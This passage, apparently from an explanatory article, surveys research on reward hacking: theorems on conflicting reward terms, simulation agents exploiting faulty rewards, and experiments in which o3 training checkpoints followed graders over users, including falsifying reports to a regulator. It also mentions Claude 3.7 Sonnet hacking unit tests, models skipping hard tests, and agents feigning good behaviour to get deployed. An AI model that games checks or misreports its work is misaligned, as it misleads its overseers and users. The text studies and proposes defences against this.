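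The general proof works the same way. If two rewards are unhackable and neither is trivial, some policy is best on both and another is worst on both. Mix these two, following the best policy with probability p and the worst one otherwise, and both rewards rise in a straight line with p. Any other policy π has the same task reward as the mixture at some p = α, and the same total as the mixture at some p = β. If α and β differ, a mixture with p between them beats π on one reward and loses to it on the other. For the long-winded policy, α is 0.5 and β is 0.2. An unhackable pair must have α = β for every policy, which makes the total a straight-line function of the task reward:

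J_total(π) = a × J_task(π) + b, with a > 0.

An added term is guaranteed not to conflict with the task reward only if its expected sum is the same for every policy, as with potential-based shaping, or changes in fixed proportion to the task reward without outweighing it. Terms for length, novelty and style normally meet neither condition.

The mixture requires an agent that remembers its initial choice. An agent in a hallway that picks left or right afresh at every step wanders back and forth instead of committing to one randomly chosen direction. Skalse and colleagues proved the same result for agents that choose each action from the current state alone. Their proof uses visit counts, the discounted number of times a policy is expected to take each action in each state. Expected return is the sum of each visit count multiplied by the corresponding reward. If a policy gives every action some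 probability, small changes to it can shift the counts in any direction the environment allows. Unless the expected returns under both rewards rise in exactly the same direction, one of these shifts raises one return and lowers the other. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates this in terms of gradients, the directions in which small changes to the policy raise each return fastest.

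The longer proof is unnecessary for language models. A model's state includes all the text so far, so a random first word can serve as the coin toss.

### Limiting the set of policies

The theorem can still hold when we ignore policies that training would never produce. Skalse and colleagues considered two restricted sets separately: policies that score close to the highest on the trained reward, and policies that are nearly deterministic. The theorem holds for both because each set contains a small region where the policy can change in any direction. It holds for all policies within a given KL divergence of a reference model for the same reason. A conflict therefore remains even if the policy stays near the starting model, though staying close can limit the damage.

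For a finite list of policies, by contrast, Skalse and colleagues proved that every reward has an unhackable partner that is neither equivalent to it nor trivial. To find one, they gradually change the reward towards another that reverses the order of some policies. Two policies must tie before they swap places, and a tie does not count as a conflict. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition, missing from the original theorem, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. The visit counts of only two policies always lie on one line, and any reward that gives the two policies different values either agrees with the original or reverses it.

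Suppose the reward for the cleaning robot from the first section now counts the attic and bedroom but still leaves out the kitchen. If the robot must choose a fixed set of rooms, this reward never conflicts with the owner's. If it can act at random, the two can conflict. Cleaning the attic on half of all days earns 0.5 and cleaning the kitchen every day earns 0, but the owner values the first at 0.5 and the second at 1.

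Designers often need only the best policy to stay the best, whatever happens to the others. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which changes to a reward achieve this. The new reward R′ must allow a value Ψ(s) for each state such that

E[R′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every action a, with equality only for the actions that were best under the old reward. A penalty on actions that no best policy ever takes passes this test, however large it is. If the most successful coding agents never deleted files outside the project, designers could penalise deletion as heavily as they liked without changing which policy is best. In the three-policy example, the policy with the highest solve rate did break rules, so a heavy enough penalty changed the winner. The difficulty is that designers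 have to know something about the best actions, and they are training a model because they don't know them.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict. Two rewards count as hackable if they rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, even if the difference is tiny and training would never come near either policy. Experiments are needed to measure how often training finds a harmful conflict.

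### Nine faulty rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulations: road traffic with some self-driving cars, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin control for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on the faulty rewards and measured the intended reward separately. They varied the agents' capability mainly through the size of the neural networks, which they changed by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

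| Error in the reward | Example | Rewards tested | Intended reward fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong measure | Average speed instead of journey time | 4 | 3 |
| Wrong scope | Speed measured only near a junction | 1 | 1 |

In four of the five cases, the intended reward dropped suddenly once the networks reached a certain size. The clearest example is a self-driving car joining a busy road. With smaller networks, the car learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. With larger ones, it learned to stop on the slip road and never merge. Suppose that all 20 cars travel at 20 metres per second if the car merges, and that the other 19 travel at 22 if it stops. Stopping then raises the average speed from 20 to 20.9 metres per second, even though the passengers in the stopped car never arrive.

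Wrong weights did the least harm, but the comparison is less clear than it appears in the table. In the COVID-19 simulation, the faulty reward left out the political cost of restrictions. Pan and colleagues classed this as a wrong measure, but leaving out a term is the same as giving it a weight of 0. In Riverraid, a wrong weight did not become a problem with a larger network, but it did with longer training. The intended reward rose at first and then fell while the faulty reward kept rising.

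Larger networks did not always do worse on the intended reward. In another version of Riverraid, the faulty reward was for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the intended reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better and scored higher on both. With the insulin controller, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Whether that is a failure depends on what one wants from the controller. Pan and colleagues counted it as one because their intended reward was the total cost of treatment.

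These agents learned from scratch in simulations. For language models, the evidence on size is mixed. In experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, a larger policy began to over-optimise at almost the same divergence as a smaller one. Summing accuracy and readability harmed smaller models but not the largest of the Qwen translators.

More recent work suggests that what a model tries during training also matters. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), many current models probably finish training without hacks that would have earned more reward because they never tried them. A more capable model may find more of these hacks, and may also know that something is grading it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, cite several frontier models that, during training, reasoned unprompted about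 what a grader would reward. In about 5% of sampled training episodes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader. This raises the possibility that a model begins to aim for the reward instead of only responding to it.

### Reward as a signal and reward as a goal

Yang and colleagues write that the reward function directly determines which behaviours a policy learns. Their claim is about behaviour and leaves open what the model is aiming for. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that researchers often confuse the two.

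Turner's argument starts from how reward changes a model's parameters. In the REINFORCE formula from the first section, the reward sets the direction and size of the update, and the model does not need to represent the reward. If a robot earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, the update strengthens whatever led to that action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. It strengthens thoughts about reward only if they were already helping to produce the action.

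Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce a model that seeks reward, because training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then agents that seek reward, the goal or red objects all score the same. Similarly, evolution selected animals for passing on their genes, but did not produce animals that care about this above all else.

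Turner counted an agent as a reward optimiser only if it would reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. Turner thought trained agents might care about reward to some degree, but not as their main goal.

*When is reward ever the optimization target* recounts that the writer Gwern disagreed, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The argument is strongest for agents that plan by comparing the predicted rewards of different actions. Turner later limited the essay's claim to methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, which adjust a policy without planning this way. GRPO is also such a method, so Gwern's objection does not settle whether reward is the target in most of the training described so far.

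Another objection is that Turner's robot has to discover that reward exists, while a language model has read about reinforcement learning, graders and test suites before its first update. It can already produce a thought such as "the checker probably looks only at the format", and training will strengthen that thought if it leads to reward. Turner acknowledges that starting from a language model could make a difference, but does not analyse this case.

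In a review posted with the essay, Olli Järviniemi accepted that reward is not by definition a model's goal but thought some forms of reward-seeking very likely. Järviniemi's example was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that hacked unit tests. That example is ambiguous, because a model can also hack tests out of habit. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model may learn to mark difficult tests as "skip" without any reasoning about reward. Conversely, a model that does reason about reward may behave well because it expects good behaviour to score well.

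A composite reward allows still more possibilities. *The behavioral selection model* considers a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model. Several kinds of agent could earn the maximum:

- An agent that pursues the total reward.
- An agent with some long-term aim of its own, which earns reward so that developers will deploy it.
- An agent with a mixture of drives, one to pass tests (including wrong ones) and another to please the reward model.

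All three behave alike in training, but they could behave very differently once nobody is scoring them. Varied training favours the more general aims, because an agent with a separate habit for each reward has nothing to guide it in an unfamiliar environment. But if developers reuse a few kinds of reward, a habit for each may be enough. The goblins in ChatGPT look more like a habit, since they also appeared under prompts where the style reward did not apply.

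### Setting the grader against the user

Observing a model under its usual reward cannot separate these explanations, so Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about their graders. Their team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies scheming by AI systems. One experiment used two ways of writing the same Python code, a for-loop and a more compact form called a list comprehension:

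1. They wrote synthetic papers, news articles and textbooks describing graders that reward list comprehensions and users who prefer for-loops.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences reversed.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and counted how often each wrote a comprehension.

The measure is

grader gap = rate when the grader favours comprehensions − rate when the user favours comprehensions.

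If the copies used comprehensions 70% and 30% of the time, the gap would be 40 percentage points. A model that followed the user's preference would have a negative gap, and one that always wrote comprehensions would have a gap of 0. The opposing preference is essential because, if the documents described only the grader, a model might write comprehensions because it inferred that users wanted them too, or because it had read so much about them. The researchers avoided stating the preferences in the prompt because models can treat such claims as suspicious.

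They applied the test to checkpoints (saved versions) from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across three features of coding style, the grader gap tended to grow as training went on. The checkpoints often followed the grader even against the stated wishes of users or of OpenAI's leadership. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and leadership, the average gap stayed small. Reinforcement learning had therefore made the model more responsive to graders specifically, rather than to authority in general.

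This result does not meet Turner's definition of a reward optimiser, because coding style is a harmless choice and the model completes the task either way. Two further tests came closer. In one, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could not finish its task without it. In the other, it faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost and leadership demanded honesty, or the reverse. Which version the model had learned had little effect on the early checkpoint's honesty but a large effect on the late checkpoint's.

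Højmark and colleagues tested the measure on models with known tendencies. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to hack rewards. That version had an average gap of 86 points for comprehensions, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A weaker reward hacker based on Kimi K2.5 changed much less. The researchers also trained three models, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each model was trained to please.

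The unmodified model has a gap of 33 points, so a positive gap does not indicate unusual training. Comparing checkpoints is more informative than any single figure. The o3 results come from one run, and from versions that OpenAI had not yet given safety training, so they are weak evidence of how strong the tendency is in released models. The measure also does not show whether a model values approval for its own sake or uses it to protect some other goal. It does undermine the assumption that a model trained on reward will remain indifferent to it, though Turner is still right that such training does not produce reward-seeking by definition.

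How developers should repair a bad term depends on whether the model has learned a habit or acts on what it predicts the grader will reward. Removing the term stops training from strengthening a habit, but more training may be needed to weaken it. If the model acts on predictions about the grader, a new penalty may teach it only that the grader has changed, and it could return to the old behaviour wherever it predicts no penalty.

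### Four checks

The simplest check is to log every reward term separately. In the three-policy example, this would reveal the drop in solved tasks that the total hides. Separate logs let Wang and colleagues see their critique-writing model fail. With GRPO, developers should also log each term's spread and its correlation with the advantage, which show the term's effective weight. These logs miss anything that no term measures. In the nine-token forecasting model, the loss of reasoning was visible in the length of the responses but not in the reward terms.

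Removing one term at a time tests whether that term caused a problem, as Peng, Ouyang and colleagues did with the two parts of their length penalty. OpenAI published no such test for flattery or goblins. In the earlier flattery example, adding each change on its own revealed no problem, but removing any one of the three from the full set puts the frank answer back in front, which shows that each contributed. If each change had reduced the frank answer's 0.20 lead by 0.12 instead of 0.08, removing one would also reveal nothing, because the remaining two would be enough to make flattery win. Developers would then have to remove terms in pairs.

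These comparisons need repeated runs, because chance alone can produce small differences, as it probably did between Liu and colleagues' two equivalent methods.

A measure not used in training can reveal a fault in the reward itself, as Verma's held-out questions did for the search agent. Developers have to keep measuring throughout training, because early agreement between the measure and the reward is weak evidence that the reward is sound. Pan and colleagues found that faulty and intended rewards were positively correlated in most of their environments, including some where agents later hacked the reward.

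When nobody can measure the intended reward, Pan and colleagues suggest detecting bad policies by comparing a new policy's actions with those of a trusted one. They tested three such detectors on five tasks. In the best result, a detector gave a bad policy a higher warning score than an acceptable one 89% of the time. Random guessing would achieve 50%, and each detector scored below 60% on at least one task.

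An outside measure can't reveal a fault that it shares with the reward, as when OpenAI's A/B test failed to reveal the flattery. It also stops being independent if developers use it to choose among many versions, because they are then selecting for high scores on it. A model that follows its beliefs about graders may also behave well in an evaluation only because it infers what the evaluators want. The contrastive test can detect this, but it requires permission to fine-tune the model.

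Capping a bonus, or giving it only for correct answers, can repair the reward and also test how the model was earning the bonus. If accuracy recovers once the bonus requires a correct answer, as it did with Li, Woo and colleagues' reward for short responses, the model had probably been earning the bonus with wrong answers.

If accuracy falls by more than the cap allows for the best policy, the weights alone cannot explain the loss, and developers should examine how the algorithm turns rewards into updates. Accuracy fell this far in the same researchers' runs with a small bonus for negative answers.

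Neither repair detects gaming in correct answers, such as the repeated critiques in Wang and colleagues' experiment. A condition also depends on an accurate check, because a wrong program that the checker accepts still earns the bonus.
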